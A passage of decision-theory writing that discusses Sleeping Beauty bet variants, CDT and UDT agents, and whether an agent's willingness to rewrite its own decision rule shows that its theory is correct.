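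The changes agents would make to themselves are even weaker evidence of whether their decision theory is right. In Dai's population, a CDT agent does not want to start cooperating, and a UDT agent does not want to start defecting because she expects the others like her to make the same change. An agent whose only rule was never to change her rules would not want to change either, however badly she chose. A theory's followers may therefore endorse it for poor reasons, just as they may pay to abandon it because somebody is rewarding a mistake.

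Bets A and B mainly test what to do at a waking, given a decision theory and a credence. Nothing in them depends on what Beauty was like before Sunday, so an engineer and a CDT agent who could change herself on Sunday would want the same behaviour. The two can want different behaviour if a predictor examines Beauty before she has a chance to change. In Sleeping Counterfact, what they both want differs from what a CDT agent would choose when asked to pay, because on Sunday, before any scan, she would welcome a rule of paying, but after Tails she sees no reason to pay.

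An offer made at a waking needs more careful interpretation. With a full reset, the price Beauty would pay for a new rule shows only how her theory evaluates today's act. With a memory-only reset, she may pay for the rule because it leaves a record, even if her theory already handles the bet correctly. To find out whether she would rather follow another theory, the researchers should make the offer on Sunday and ensure that she cannot learn from the new rule which day it is.
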